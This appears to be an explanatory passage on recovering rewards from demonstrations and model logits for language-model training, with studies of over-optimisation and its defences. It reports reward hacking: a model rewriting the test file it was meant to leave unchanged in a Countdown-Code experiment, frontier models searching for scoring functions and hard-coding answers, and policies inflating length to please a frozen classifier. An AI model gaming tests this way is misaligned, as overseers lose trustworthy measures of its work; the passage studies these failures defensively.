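A recovered reward could also supplement a final score from a reward model or an automatic checker. The simplest method is to add them, but this changes the training objective. Suppose a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer zero, and the recovered token rewards add up to −5 for the correct answer and +5 for the wrong one. With a weight of 0.1 on the recovered reward, both answers earn 0.5 in total, so training doesn't favor the correct one.

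Potential-based shaping avoids this problem because it leaves the best policy unchanged. Let $\Phi(s)$ be the weighted sum of the recovered rewards so far, with $\Phi = 0$ at the end of the response. Without discounting, the shaped rewards from step $t$ to the end, including the final score $R$, add up to

$$R-\Phi(s_t).$$

In REINFORCE, subtracting $\Phi(s_t)$ affects only the noise in the gradient, and reduces it only if $\Phi$ helps predict the final score, as PPO's value model does. In experiments by Wulfmeier and colleagues, the recovered rewards had a correlation of only 0.17 with correct answers to mathematics problems, so they might not predict the final score well.

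The success of token-level rewards in Dense-Path REINFORCE is only indirect evidence for this use, because its total reward also came from the recovered reward, not a checker. Wiliński and colleagues describe a closer example, a 2026 method called VARL that combines an automatic checker with a classifier trained on demonstrations. The classifier rewards qualities the checker doesn't test, but it scores outputs that have passed the check and doesn't assign credit to individual tokens.

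### Reconstructing a trained model's reward

Inverse reinforcement learning might also help auditors find out which goals a model learned in training. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Insights from the Inverse* on two very small Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They first used RLHF to make the models less toxic, with a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then tried to recover a reward from the models' behaviour.

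The method adds a linear layer to the frozen language model and trains it to score non-toxic text from the RLHF model above toxic text from the earlier version, with a larger penalty when it gets this order wrong. On test sentences, half of them toxic, the recovered reward was right 84.2% of the time for the smaller model and 88.5% for the larger one, although the paper's abstract gives a maximum of 85%.

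The researchers also used the recovered rewards to train new models. The table gives the probability of toxic output on RealToxicityPrompts, a standard test set.

| Model | After SFT | RLHF with the original reward | RLHF with the recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 12.4% | 6.7 ± 0.4% | 6.2 ± 1.0% |
| 410 million parameters | 23.7% | 22.2 ± 1.2% | 22.3 ± 0.6% |

For the smaller model, the recovered reward reduced toxicity about as much as the original reward did. The result for the larger model is less informative because RLHF hardly changed its toxicity.

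The accuracy figures are limited evidence that the method would be useful for auditing. They measure agreement with human toxicity labels, on which the recovered rewards slightly outperformed the original reward, but an auditor would need to know whether the recovered reward reproduces the original, including its mistakes. The method also starts with text already sorted into toxic and non-toxic, so an auditor could use it to check for a suspected goal but would be unlikely to discover an unexpected one.

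The recovered reward was not unique. Eight versions from one training run classified text about equally well, but some mainly penalised toxic text while others mainly rewarded non-toxic text. Joselowitz and colleagues consider this an advantage because developers can choose the version that suits their needs. It is a drawback for an auditor, because the versions could disagree about new kinds of text and the model's behaviour on the tested text doesn't show which one is right.

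## Does doing without preference data prevent reward hacking?

Doing without preference data does not prevent reward hacking. Reward hacking can happen whenever training pushes a policy to maximise an imperfect measure of quality, and a reward recovered from demonstrations or logits is also imperfect. The risk is lower when the training objective is to match demonstrated behaviour, with no extra reward for going beyond it. In one 2026 experiment, a classifier trained on demonstrations cut the exploitation of a faulty checker from over 96% to 1%. In another, a classifier that stayed fixed during training led a model to write answers almost three times as long as the demonstrations.

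### How over-optimisation works

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a policy is optimised heavily against a reward model. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimised policies against the proxies, using either PPO or best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

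Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. The gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each experiment. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, for example, the gold score peaks at 1 when $n$ is about 147 and falls to 0.66 when $n$ is 60,000. Larger proxies and more data gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies learned very little.

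This decline requires proxy errors that get worse in the kinds of text that optimisation favours. The gold model always marked its higher-scoring response as the better one, so labelling mistakes did not cause the decline. If the proxy's only error were independent, normally distributed noise added to the gold score, choosing responses with higher proxy scores would still raise the gold score, though by less than expected. A reward learned from demonstrations can also have errors that get worse in the text that optimisation favours.

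### Over-optimisation without a reward model

DPO is vulnerable to reward hacking even though it has no separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each with seven strengths of KL penalty. GPT-4 judged the summaries against human ones. As the policies moved further from the reference model, win rates rose and then fell, much as the gold score did in the earlier experiments.

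With a weak penalty, most runs did best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate but did not eliminate over-optimisation.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute it to the preference comparisons leaving much of the policy undetermined. Suppose one annotator prefers response A to response B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has judged response C. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, the DPO loss depends only on the ratio between their new probabilities. A policy that gives A and B 45% each and C 10% has the same loss as one that gives A and B 5% each and C 90%. In a small simulated task with a single preference pair, all three methods made the sequences in the pair less likely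 and moved probability to sequences outside the data.

These methods still use preference data, so the experiment shows only that removing the reward model is not enough to prevent reward hacking. Automatic checkers provide a more direct test because they involve no preferences. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that reinforcement learning can lead models to unintended solutions that earn a high reward, so developers have to design training tasks carefully.

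Recent frontier models have looked for such solutions too. According to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), models have tried to find the scoring function in evaluation systems, searched online for existing answers and hard-coded answers to programming tasks. AISI calls this cheating without necessarily implying an intent to deceive. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five OpenAI and Anthropic models in AISI's cybersecurity tests tried to get around the rules. GPT-5.4's cheating rate was 14.1%. Developers combine several kinds of training, so we can't tell from these results how much of the cheating comes from preference data, checkers or anything else.

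### Why a recovered reward might be safer

RLHF can fail when the policy finds text that the reward model scores too highly. Computing the reward from a language model's logits removes that source of error, because it needs no network trained on comparisons. The reward is also based on text that people wrote, so strange text that a preference model overrates would usually be very unlikely under a model trained on demonstrations. If 200 tokens of gibberish have a probability of 1% each, their total log-probability is −921, compared with −139 for 200 tokens with a probability of 50% each.

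This is an advantage, but it mainly protects against text that looks unusual. A fluent answer containing a common mistake can still have a high likelihood.

Rewards based on the ratio of two models' probabilities lose some of this protection. Suppose a strange token's probability rises from 0.00001% at the halfway checkpoint of SFT to 0.0001% at the end. Dense-Path REINFORCE would give this token a reward of $\log 10$, or about 2.3. It would give the same reward to a sensible token whose probability rises from 5% to 50%, although the policy will rarely sample the strange token at first.

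### Matching a policy and maximising a reward

Let $\pi_E$ be the demonstrators' policy. One way to use demonstrations is to train a policy $\pi$ to minimise a divergence such as $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_E)$. This objective reaches its minimum when $\pi = \pi_E$, so further changes to the policy cannot improve it.

Another way is to recover a reward once, freeze it and maximise it. Take the reward $\log(\pi_E/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which an ideal classifier would learn if it compared demonstrations with the reference model's responses. With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the optimal policy is

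$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_E(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

At $\beta = 1$ this is $\pi_E$, so the two approaches agree. At smaller values, the optimum moves beyond the demonstrators. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the demonstrators occasionally give a very long one that the reference model almost never gives:

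| Policy | Short answer | Detailed answer | Very long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 69.9% | 30% | 0.1% |
| Demonstrators, and optimum at $\beta = 1$ | 50% | 48% | 2% |
| Optimum at $\beta = 0.5$ | 23.4% | 50.3% | 26.2% |
| Optimum at $\beta = 0.25$ | 0.1% | 1.2% | 98.7% |

The very long answer is the demonstrators' least common choice, but it has the highest reward because its probability rose twentyfold. The reward exactly captures the ratio between the two policies, yet maximising it still produces behaviour that the demonstrators rarely showed. If the 2% were an estimation error, matching would reproduce the error in one response in 50, while optimising the frozen reward at $\beta = 0.25$ would produce it in almost every response.

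SFT and on-policy distillation match a target. Reinforcement learning on a frozen endogenous reward and Dense-Path REINFORCE both maximise a reward, and the KL penalty in Dense-Path REINFORCE is too weak to prevent this. Inverse-Q* matches a target, but when its contrast strength is above 1, that target lies beyond the stronger of its two policies, so it can overshoot in much the same way as the maximising methods.

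Adversarial methods can belong to either group, depending on whether the classifier keeps learning. An ideal classifier newly trained to distinguish the policy in the last row of the table from the demonstrators would give the very long answer only a 2% chance of being a demonstration. Training would then push the policy back toward the demonstrators' behavior.

### What matching does not fix

A policy that matches its target perfectly also copies the target's faults. If demonstrators cheat on 10% of tasks, the policy will cheat on 10% too. Perfect matching at least keeps the fault from becoming more common, which is a useful guarantee when the demonstrations are mostly good.

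In Inverse-Q*, the choice of target policy carries the same risk. A written principle that calls for background information may produce a teacher that pads its answers, and a student that copies this teacher exactly will have a loss of zero. Because the training loss doesn't measure whether the target was a good choice, developers need a separate measure of quality.

Another weakness of endogenous rewards is that a high likelihood doesn't imply a good answer. In RLHF, the policy has to find the errors in a separate reward model. With an endogenous reward, the policy starts as the same model that supplies the reward, so its mistakes often earn a high reward from the beginning. Training can then strengthen the model's biases, as Li and colleagues concede in *Generalist Reward Models*. It can also make the model's answers shorter and less varied.

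### A shortcut through length

PARED scores responses with a simple classifier that uses eight features. People can read the classifier's weights, so they can see clearly how a model exploits the recovered reward. Wiliński and colleagues fitted the classifier once, froze it and trained the SFT version of Qwen2.5-3B against it. During training, the average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, while the demonstrations averaged 532.

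The classifier's weights on length explain why. Length, measured in units of 2,048 tokens, had a weight of 2.57 for adult users and 3.75 for children, and its square had weights of 2.75 and 0.88. Ignoring interactions with other features, going from 574 to 1,480 tokens multiplies the classifier's odds that a response is a demonstration by about 11 for adults and 8 for children. Both weights are positive for each group, so more length always raises this part of the score, which therefore could not peak at the right length of about 532 tokens.

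By the end, a random demonstration outscored a random response from the policy only 7.6% of the time. The classifier usually scored the policy's responses as more like demonstrations than the demonstrations themselves. This is a useful warning sign, because a policy that merely matched the demonstrators would bring the figure to about 50%.

When the researchers refitted the classifier on recent responses during training, average length stayed near 648 tokens and the figure near 54%. They also repeated the experiment without length as a feature. The table gives win rates against the original Qwen model:

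| Starting model | Features | Frozen classifier | Refitted classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | With length | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| SFT | With length | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Original | Without length | 83.2% | 84.6% |
| SFT | Without length | 83.7% | 84.6% |

SFT alone reached 79.0%, so training against the frozen classifier with length made the SFT model much worse. Any bias the judge has toward long answers evidently wasn't strong enough to offset the decline.

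Refitting fixed this, but so did leaving out the length feature, even with a frozen classifier. For the original model, leaving out length worked considerably better than refitting. It also changes an earlier conclusion about PARED, because without the length feature PARED did better than SFT even when it started from the original model. Removing a feature takes less work than refitting, but developers first have to know which feature the policy will exploit, and a neural reward model has no list of features to inspect.

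Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that over-optimisation remains a risk. A refitted classifier can correct only what its features measure, so a policy could still change in ways that none of the eight features capture.

### Demonstrations as a guard on a checker

VARL, the method mentioned earlier that combines a checker with a classifier, uses demonstrations to make a checker harder to exploit. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, multiply the two signals:

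$$R(x,y) = \mathbf{1}[y \text{ passes the check}] \times D(x,y),$$

where $D$ is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the response is a demonstration. A response that fails the check earns nothing, however human it looks. The classifier keeps learning as the policy changes.

The main experiment on reward hacking used Countdown-Code, in which a model has to combine three or four numbers to reach a target. The model returns one file with its solution and another with the test, which it is supposed to leave unchanged. During training, the checker runs the returned test, so a model can pass by rewriting it. A hidden copy of the original test measures whether the solution is correct. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the demonstrations, and 10% of them contained this hack.

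Ordinary reinforcement learning on the checker taught Qwen2.5-3B to stop doing the arithmetic and change the test instead. Its hack rate, the share of responses that passed the returned test minus the share that passed the original, stayed above 96% at all three KL weights (0, 0.001 and 0.01). With VARL, the hack rate was 1%, and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, nearly as high as that of a model trained on the original test. Hacking appeared briefly around step 30 and then faded, probably because the classifier had learned to recognise it.

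This is strong evidence that demonstrations can help against a known type of hack. The result is also better than we would expect from matching the demonstrations alone. If 2% of the policy's passing responses were hacks, compared with 10% of the demonstrations, an ideal classifier would give a hack an 83% chance of being a demonstration and an honest solution only 48%. The reward would then encourage more hacking. Perhaps the policy's hacks looked different from o4-mini's, or the policy had come to produce hacks too rarely to learn from them. In either case, a longer run or a different set of demonstrations might do worse.

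Multiplying the signals rather than adding them also mattered. Suppose honest attempts pass 20% of the time and look like demonstrations 50% of the time, while hacks always pass but look like demonstrations only 5% of the time. Honest attempts then get a higher average reward than hacks if the signals are multiplied (0.10 versus 0.05), but a lower one if they are added (0.70 versus 1.05). In the experiment, adding the signals worked much less well than multiplying them on Countdown-Code, though the choice made little difference on a bug-fixing task.

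Damani and colleagues say the KL penalty fails because it works on tokens, and a hacked response can reuse most of the SFT model's usual tokens. The penalty can be much smaller than the gain from hacking. Suppose the SFT model changes the test in 1% of its responses. A policy that always changes the test, but is otherwise the same, has a KL divergence of $\log 100$, or about 4.6, from the SFT model. With a KL weight of 0.01, the penalty is about 0.046, while raising the pass rate from 20% to 100% adds 0.8 to the reward.

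VARL also helped when a language model acted as the judge. In a story-writing task, the policy earned a reward when the judge preferred its story to a human one. With training on the judge's reward alone, more than half of the stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories. VARL's stories stayed closer to the human mix of tones, and their win rate was only slightly lower under a different judge.

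Here the classifier read short descriptions of the stories' plot, style and tone. When it read the full stories, it relied heavily on length, and response length swung up and down during training. Continual refitting therefore did not solve the length problem in this case. Damani and colleagues also say that their engineering work reduced instability but did not eliminate it.

### Doing without the checker as well

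*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) introduces RARO, a method that learns from demonstrations alone, without a checker. RARO starts from maximum likelihood and improves the reward as AIHF does with demonstrations, by raising it for demonstrated responses and lowering it for the policy's own. The two effects cancel once the policy matches the demonstrators, so in principle RARO is a matching method.

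The same language model acts as both critic and policy. The critic receives a question with an expert's answer and the policy's answer, reasons about them, and either picks the one it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. The critic gets a point for identifying the expert's answer, and the policy gets a point when the critic picks the policy's answer instead.

The tie option makes the policy's reward less noisy. When two answers are equally good, a critic that guesses earns 0.5 on average, so it does better to declare a tie, which earns 0.55. The policy then gets a fixed reward instead of a random one. RARO also keeps training the critic on old answers so that it doesn't forget the faults it has learned to detect.

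The table compares RARO with other ways of training Qwen2.5 models. It gives accuracy on Countdown, here a puzzle in which four numbers must make 24, and on DeepMath, a set of general mathematics problems. For poetry, it gives how often GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to an expert's.

| Training | Countdown (1.5B) | DeepMath (7B) | Poetry (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| SFT | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
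| Repeated DPO, expert answers preferred | 40.4% | 36.9% | 5.1% |
| Reward from the model's own logits | 2.2% | 49.3% | 3.9% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with a checker | 57.7% | 66.2% | – |

The logit reward differs from the endogenous reward because it is the likelihood of the expert's answer after the model's reasoning. It helped on DeepMath but hardly at all on Countdown. RARO did better on all three tasks, and on Countdown it came close to training with a checker. The two mathematics tests use correct answers that the critic didn't supply, so these gains can't come merely from exploiting the critic's errors.

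RARO's results depend on its safeguards. On DeepMath with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it reached 41.3%, but only 38.6% without the tie option and 35.4% without the stored answers, which is about the same as SFT. Cai and colleagues did not measure reward hacking directly, and poetry has no correct answer to check against. A critic that shares the policy's weights may miss the same errors as the policy, though a separate critic did slightly worse in their test.

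### Which defences address which failures?

| Defence | Failure it addresses | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty or early stopping | Drifting far from the data | Hacks that the reference model already produces occasionally |
| Refitting the classifier | Overshooting the demonstrations | Demonstrators' faults, and anything the classifier can't detect |
| Subtracting an earlier checkpoint | Favouring short or generally common text | Errors that became more common during SFT |
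| Occasional human or rule-based feedback | Shared mistakes, copied faults and a poor choice of target | Errors that the reviewers or rules miss |

The KL penalty is the most common defence, but the evidence for it is mixed. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so adding a penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier. They caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

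The right limit also depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove that, in a simplified model, the possible gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the allowed KL divergence. Letting $K$ grow beyond about $\log M$ brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million would raise the possible gain by only about a fifth.

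The test used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The square root of $\log M$ fitted the best gold scores very well. For the smallest proxy, it explained 99.2% of the variation, though plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%. The theorem covers only comparisons, but a limited set of demonstrations also contains limited information about which answers are good. Developers who maximise a recovered reward should therefore probably set a KL limit too, and raise it only slowly as they collect more data.

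Developers can also make the reward more reliable. In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) trained a preference reward model to keep generating the preferred responses while it learned to score them. With 40,000 comparisons, this raised its accuracy from 70.3% to 78.7% on HHH-Alignment, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness that differed from its training data. It also reduced over-optimisation under best-of-n sampling and PPO. Demonstration-style training can therefore make preference data safer to use, which may be more practical than replacing it.

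Subtracting a checkpoint stopped Dense-Path REINFORCE from favouring short answers, but the model would still get a positive reward for repeating a false claim it learned in the second half of SFT.

Li and colleagues suggest adding outside feedback, which is a good idea because nothing else can correct a mistake that the demonstrations, the model and the reward all share. Rule-based feedback takes little enough compute to apply to every response, but Countdown-Code shows that a policy can learn to exploit the rules.

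Human feedback has to be strong enough to outweigh the recovered reward. In the earlier question about the hottest planet, the model gives "Mercury" a probability of 50% and "Venus" 20%, so the endogenous reward for the wrong answer, "Mercury", is 0.92 points higher. If a person checks one response in ten, each check must score "Venus" more than 9.2 points above "Mercury" for the average reward to favour "Venus".
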